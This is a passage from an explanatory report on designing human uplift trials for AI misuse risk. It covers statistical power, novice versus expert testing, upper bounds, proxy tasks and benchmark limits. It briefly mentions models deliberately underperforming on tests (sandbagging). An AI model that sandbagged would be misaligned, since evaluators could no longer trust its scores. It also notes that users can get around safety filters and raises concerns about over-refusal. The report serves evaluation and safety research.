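The difference between groups therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the trial needs 16 times as many people to detect the difference equally well. For example, if AI adds 25 points for novices and 15 for experts, the average effect is 20 and the difference is 10. A trial that needs 150 people to detect the average would need 2,400 to detect the difference.

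A trial may need more people to detect a difference between novices and experts than to detect the average effect, and how many more depends on the size of the difference. If AI adds 30 points for novices and 10 for experts, the difference is as large as the average effect, and the trial needs four times as many people. If AI adds 40 points for novices and nothing for experts, the difference is twice the average effect, and the trial needs no extra people.

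The Argentine trial could detect a difference because AI had such a large effect. If its 1,174 participants formed four equal groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.12 standard deviations, and the observed difference was 0.41. Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers, but their average effect was only about 2.5 standard errors from zero. It is therefore unsurprising that they did not establish a difference between newer and longer-serving staff, since by Gelman's reasoning a true difference half the size of the average effect would typically be only about 0.6 standard errors from zero.

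Small trials also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. Gelman shows that when a trial has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference, the estimates that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times the true difference. When a small study reports a striking moderator, the difference may therefore be real but much smaller than reported.

### Which explanations have the best support

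Of the explanations that concern the work or the people doing it, differences in the task have the best support. AI helped or hurt consultants at one firm depending on the task, and hundreds of other experiments suggest that uplift depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Randomized experiments also show that newer models help people work faster, though the size of the gain varies. The choice of control group and measure must also affect the result, because together they define uplift.

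Skill in the field also matters, but whether it increases or decreases uplift depends on the task. The evidence that skill with AI matters is promising but weaker, because most studies only observed who used AI well. Scaffolding could be as important as any of these factors now that agents can do whole tasks, but the comparisons with the largest differences changed the model as well as the scaffolding.

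The differences between studies can't be divided into a percentage for each factor, because each factor's effect depends on the others. Suppose AI adds 40 points for novices and 10 for experts on a suitable task, but on an unsuitable one novices gain nothing and experts lose 10. The gap between experts on the unsuitable task and novices on the suitable one is 50 points. If we start with experts on the unsuitable task and change the task first, the task accounts for 20 points and the user for 30. If we change the user first, the user accounts for 10 and the task for 40. The task's share is therefore 40% or 80%, depending only on the order.

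Any percentage of the variation assigned to one factor would also depend on which studies researchers happened to run. If the next ten trials used similar people on a wider range of tasks, differences between tasks would explain more of it, even if AI affected everyone as before.

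## What uplift trials can and cannot show about misuse

Most uplift trials report an average effect. But most people who attempt a serious attack would fail with or without AI, and the harm may come from the few who are close to succeeding. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, which an average effect does not describe.

### How an average can hide the people who matter

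Suppose 100,000 people attempt a harmful task. Without AI, 99% of them each have a 0.001% chance of success. The other 1% are more skilled, and each has a 1% chance. About 11 people succeed, ten of them from the skilled group. AI could change this in several ways:

| What AI does | Average multiplier | People who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 11 |
| Multiplies everyone's chance by 1.2 | 1.2 | 13 |
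| Multiplies only the skilled 1%'s chance by 21 | 1.2 | 211 |
| Multiplies only the other 99%'s chance by 21 | 20.8 | 31 |

The average multiplier is the mean of each person's own multiplier. If AI helps only the skilled group, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 21 = 1.2, the same as if AI helped everyone slightly, but about 16 times as many people succeed. The last row shows the opposite case, in which AI helps nearly everyone enormously, but most of them still fail and the number of successes less than triples.

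Scores for partial progress can mislead even more. If a task has ten steps and AI helps the typical person reach the sixth step instead of the second, average progress triples even if no more people finish the task.

The example assumes that everyone tries once, that attempts are independent, that each success does equal harm, and that AI does not change who tries. Real attackers can retry or work together. If AI made the task look easier, more people might attempt it, and the number of successes could rise even if nobody's chance of succeeding improved.

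The average success rate would reveal the danger if researchers could measure it. When AI helps only the skilled group, the rate rises about 19-fold, from 0.011% to 0.211%. But trials are far too small to detect this rise. If researchers draw 75 people at random for the AI group, there is about a 47% chance (0.99^75) that none of them belongs to the skilled 1%. Any skilled people in the group would usually fail, so the group would produce at least one success only about 15% of the time. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. In a trial of that size, with 55 people in each group, the AI group would include nobody from the skilled 1% about 58% of the time.

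Researchers could solve this problem by recruiting skilled people directly. With 75 of them in each group, about 16 would succeed with AI and about one without it. But researchers would have to know in advance which skills matter.

In a trial described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices did a biological task with Beam, the company's own model, and ten did it with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so both medians were zero, and one unusually high scorer drove the difference between the groups. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives material uplift. That may be true, but the medians are poor evidence for it because they would be zero however high the other three people scored. If one novice in ten can make good use of such a model, a group of ten has a 35% chance of including no such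 person. Retesting the three, with and without AI, could have shown whether the model or their own ability explained their scores.

### Whether to test novices or experts

One reason to test novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have a PhD in biology, and one person in a million would try to cause mass harm, whatever their training. On average, about 300 people without a PhD would try, and 0.2 with one. For the two groups to cause equal harm, each person with a PhD who tried would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

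Gupta and colleagues also argue that the question in most safety frameworks is whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. They excluded people with medium or high skill, who may already be able to plan an attack, reasoning that including them would confuse existing ability with AI's contribution and inflate the measured effect. For most of the study, they also excluded people with no technical training, who they thought could not act on a model's advice.

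A randomised trial can easily address the concern about experts' existing ability, because comparing them with a control group of equally able experts controls for it. The argument about which users policies cover is stronger, but it applies only to policies about novices. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, for example, concerns skilled teams.

The main reason to test experts is that they are closer to success, so a little help could be enough. They know what to ask and are more likely to recognise a wrong answer. Some past attackers also had advanced training. Aum Shinrikyo, the group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

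The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar case about groups. States and other well-resourced groups may gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest gain could matter more when they can combine it with specialists, unpublished data and automated laboratories. Insiders are a separate concern because they can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

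Expert uplift might also give early warning of novice uplift. If a model can guide a novice through a difficult procedure, an earlier model could probably have helped a partly trained person with the hardest step. This is plausible for laboratory work but less certain for cyberattacks, where an agent that needs little from its user could give novices and experts the same ability at almost the same time.

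Both sides are arguing about parts of the same calculation:

extra successes = people in the group × share who try × increase in their chance of success

Suppose that in the imagined country, AI raises a novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and an expert's by 10 points. The expected number of extra successes is 0.03 among the novices and 0.02 among the experts. A small change in any of the inputs would reverse the order, and nobody knows them well, especially the share of people who would try. Testing only one group could therefore miss much of the risk.

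So far, researchers have tested novices far more thoroughly than experts. A May 2026 literature review found 11 relevant trials of biological uplift, but no laboratory trial with experts. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti explains that such trials are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and work that could be misused needs closer oversight. Righetti still thinks researchers should start piloting them now.

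Experts also differ greatly, so two small groups may be unequal by chance. In a crossover trial, each expert would do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. This compares each expert with themselves, so the trial needs fewer experts. However, an expert who learns a technique from AI during the first task can still use it in the second, which would make AI look less helpful.

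### Which groups a trial needs

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. They then calculate two ratios:

uplift: U = people with AI ÷ people alone

synergy: S = people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

In the trial of kidney specialists, U was about 1.5 and S about 0.75. AI helped the doctors, but they would have done better by copying its answers. An attacker could also copy the AI's answers on a task that needs no physical work. For such tasks, evaluators should assume that a determined user can achieve at least the AI-alone result, even if typical participants do not.

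The uplift ratio, U, is unreliable when very few people in the control group succeed, and also when many do. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. But a small control group can have no successes by chance. If each person has a 1% chance of succeeding, a group of 75 will have no successes 47% of the time, and a single chance success in the AI group would then make U infinite. When more than 20% of the control group succeeds, U cannot reach 5. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns, so a rule based on that figure could miss a large gain on an easier task.

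A trial also needs to separate how well people use AI today from how well they would use the same model a few years after its release, when they have had more practice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said people often confuse the two. A trial with ordinary volunteers can measure only the first. To estimate the second, researchers could add a group with thorough training, strong scaffolding and more computing power for each answer, all of which Vaccaro and colleagues list as likely to increase uplift.

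Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task with the internet, 8% with ordinary access to AI, and 25% with AI, training and scaffolding. Ordinary access adds 3 points at release, and the result with training and scaffolding suggests that another 17 could follow as users and tools improve. If researchers put the trained users into the ordinary AI group, they would get one average that measures neither gain. The training should cover how to use AI, not how to do the task, because otherwise the extra points may have little to do with the model.

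Volunteers also have weaker motives than real attackers. Paying them for success would help, but it would tempt the control group to use AI secretly. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops and offering an amnesty after the study so that people could admit to cheating.

Researchers should also break results down by skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate figures for different kinds of user and levels of expertise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says researchers should specify the subgroups in advance and measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before randomising them. For trials with fewer than 500 people, it recommends randomising within blocks of similar participants, so that each trial group gets about the same mix. This makes the comparison fairer, but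 a small trial still cannot measure a modest difference in uplift between novices and experts.

### Reporting upper bounds beside averages

An estimate of average uplift should be reported with an upper bound because the true effect may be larger. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the pooled estimate for a typical task was a 1.42-fold increase in success, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That result can be described as "no significant uplift" or as "uplift of up to 2.6 times", and a company deciding whether to release a model should pay more attention to the second description.

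Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for this purpose. Before the trial, researchers choose the largest uplift they would accept as harmless. They can then call the model safe in this respect only if the whole interval lies below that limit. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate would have passed with a threefold limit but failed with a twofold one.

The choice of test also affects which trials developers have reason to run. If they have to act only when a trial finds a significant effect, small trials are the easiest to pass because they seldom find one. Small trials become the hardest to pass if developers instead have to show that uplift is below a limit.

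Upper bounds also show how little a complete lack of successes can prove. If nobody among n people succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is roughly

3 ÷ n

If no participant in a trial succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of participants. That limit is 4% for 75 people and 1% for 300. If 1,000 people a year attempted the task, a rate of 4% would mean 40 successes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 participants, more than almost any uplift trial has had. Evaluators therefore need other evidence, such as where people get stuck or how many would realistically try, to rule out rare successes.

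A larger trial estimates the average more precisely, but it does not bring that average closer to what the best users can do. To measure the best users, researchers could report the score that the top tenth of participants reached, or how many people met a fixed standard. The highest score among 75 people is partly luck, so the top scorers should do a second task before anyone treats their results as typical of skilled users.

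Relying on upper bounds could block some legitimate research, because every uncertain trial could lead to stricter filters. Righetti expects wrongly refused scientific questions to matter more as AI becomes more useful to science. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can lead to unnecessarily burdensome obligations as well as false confidence. A developer could reduce this risk by running a larger trial, which would lower the upper bound if the model is safe.

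### Deciding in advance what would count

A company that sees the results before defining its threshold can find a reason to discount them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's framework for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material.

Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, later defined material uplift numerically. In their study of 527 participants, experts graded plans without knowing who had used AI. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scale on the same measure, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological part of the study met this rule. Because the rule had been set beforehand, this result led Amazon to add training data and update its content filters. A retest found that the model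 no longer met the criteria.

The rule still compares averages, so it can miss large gains by a few people. Suppose a group has 45 people, and AI improves four of their plans by 80 points out of 100 but leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by about 7 points, which is below the 10-point minimum. A second rule could cover this case by limiting how many plans may pass a fixed standard.

Researchers also disagree about which mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and they warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a strict cut-off of p < 0.005 for new claims, because false positives could set bad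 precedents in a young field. Gupta and colleagues used the usual cut-off of 0.05 but applied a strict correction for multiple tests.

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 significance cut-off has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. Raising the chance to 95% at the stricter cut-off would take about two and a half times as many participants as the original trial.

The two positions suit different uses of a trial. A scientist should have strong evidence before announcing a new effect. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard has to compare the harm of missing a real danger with the harm of adding an unnecessary safeguard. If the first harm is 20 times as large, the safeguard is worth adding once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. By that standard, a developer who waited for p < 0.005 would often add the safeguard too late.

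The guidelines are new, and nobody has tested whether following them improves trials. They call for expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses the adapted parts to inform policy. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested the simpler step of asking decision-makers, before a trial starts, what they think each possible result would mean for the real world.

### Time limits, delays and cost

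Attackers can take much longer than participants in most trials. Gupta and colleagues gave people six hours to write a plan, and those who revised theirs with AI had another four. The researchers told graders to allow for the time limit by accepting brief notes where the writer could clearly have added detail. But a person with months to prepare could also find mistakes, learn the subject and try again. Even within a few hours, the novices in Zhang's trial kept improving with AI.

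Longer trials create other problems. The control group has more opportunities to use AI, and the developer may update the model before the trial ends. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want developers to guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of the model for the whole study. Recording results at regular intervals would show whether uplift was still growing when the trial ended.

Even a short trial may be too slow for a commercial release. In a post for METR, Righetti writes that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned deployment. Righetti proposes testing every model with benchmarks and running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as new models came out.

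Running an uplift trial after release works only if the developer can still correct its mistakes. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Developers cannot take back published weights, so they have to run the trial before releasing them.

Reflection AI published Beam's weights after judging that the model added no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. That comparison fits a decision about one release, but small gains compound across releases. If ten releases each raised people's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, the chance would end up 2.6 times as high.

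Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict uplift between trials:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a new model's score on a benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. A high prediction would lead to a new trial with people. However, there is little data for estimating the weights. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, which together give only nine uplift ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5. The tasks also differ, and several of the ratios come from the same study. With so few results, many sets of weights would fit the earlier trials equally well but give different predictions for a stronger model.

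Cost is a weaker objection to uplift trials than it seems. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks. Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but models often beat experts on it within months, after which the benchmark can no longer help rule out danger. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants.

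Skilled staff are harder to find than funding for these trials. Setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get their 527 participants, and needed four to six expert ratings for each plan. They suggest that AI could do a first round of grading for experts to check, though evaluators would have to make sure it did not favour plans written with AI.

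Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti thinks recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts building them only after a trial reveals a problem would therefore have to delay its release or go ahead without safeguards.

### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

Researchers cannot let participants carry out an attack, so they use a harmless task or have experts judge a written plan. Either way, they have to assume that the result is informative about real attacks. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal ethics review for such trials, but researchers cannot learn from a review how well the substitute task represents a real attack.

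Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on another. Researchers would describe each task by features such as the expertise, tools and time it requires, then calculate how similar two tasks are. They would also measure uplift on pairs of tasks to see how well one result predicts the other. Researchers cannot safely measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, so they would have to validate the method on pairs of safer tasks and hope that it still works when the second task involves a real weapon.

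The suggested standard is also low. In one part of the paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept a substitute task if uplift on it has a correlation of 0.25 with uplift on the real task, so one explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. With the made-up values in their worked example, even a substitute with no similarity to the real task would have a 68% chance of being judged valid. Researchers would need real data before they could rely on the method.

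Secrecy makes the evidence harder to check. Sharing data and materials is good scientific practice, but publishing a collection of attack plans is dangerous. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, which would not help an attacker to know. For more sensitive material, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep secure registries, where independent reviewers could check a trial's plan before it starts.

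### The case for testing the AI alone

Given these difficulties, developers could rely on tests of the AI alone. These tests are quick, and evaluators can repeat them on every model without recruiting participants. Differences between users do not affect the score, and those differences may matter less anyway as agents do more of the work.

AI-alone tests were most useful when models were weak. Righetti explains that as long as models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out danger. Models now outperform experts on most of those benchmarks, so companies can no longer use the scores this way.

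Even a low score is not conclusive, because the model may have refused, lacked the right tools or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

How much a human trial adds depends on the task. If an agent can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, evaluators do not need a trial with 150 novices to show that beginners have access to that ability, although a small trial could show how many can set up the agent. If people have to do part of the work by hand, as in a biology laboratory, tests of the AI alone cannot replace the trial.

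### Which errors overstate risk and which understate it

| Feature of the evaluation | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short time limit | Understates | Attackers can spend months learning and retrying |
| Untrained users or weak scaffolding | Understates | Users and tools improve after release |
| Average includes people who barely used AI | Understates | A determined attacker would use it |
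| Control group secretly uses AI | Understates | The difference between the groups shrinks |
| Only one route to harm tested | Understates | AI may help more on another route |
| Small trial that has to reach significance | Understates | It will often miss a real effect |
| Experts grade written plans | Overstates | A well-written plan may not work |
| No defenders or police | Overstates | Real attackers can be caught |
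| Safety filters switched off | Overstates | The public version may refuse, unless users can get around the filters |
| Control group tries less hard | Overstates | Some of the difference is effort |
| High AI-alone score on a task with physical steps | Overstates | Users may fail at the practical work |
| Laboratory and materials provided | Either | More people succeed, but any help AI gives in obtaining supplies is left out |
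| Volunteers in place of attackers | Either | They have weaker motives but need not hide what they are doing |

Most trials contain some errors that overstate uplift and others that understate it, and these may not cancel out. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety filters, so their result could be too high for the public versions of the models. They also gave participants only four hours of training with AI, so it could be too low for practised users. Righetti says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect on biology.

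Knowing whether a trial is likely to overestimate or underestimate uplift can still help evaluators interpret its result. Finding very little uplift is better evidence of safety when the users were trained and had strong scaffolding, plenty of time and no filters than when they were untrained volunteers with only an afternoon. If those volunteers show a large uplift, the trial probably underestimates the danger, provided they did the task and didn't just write a convincing plan.
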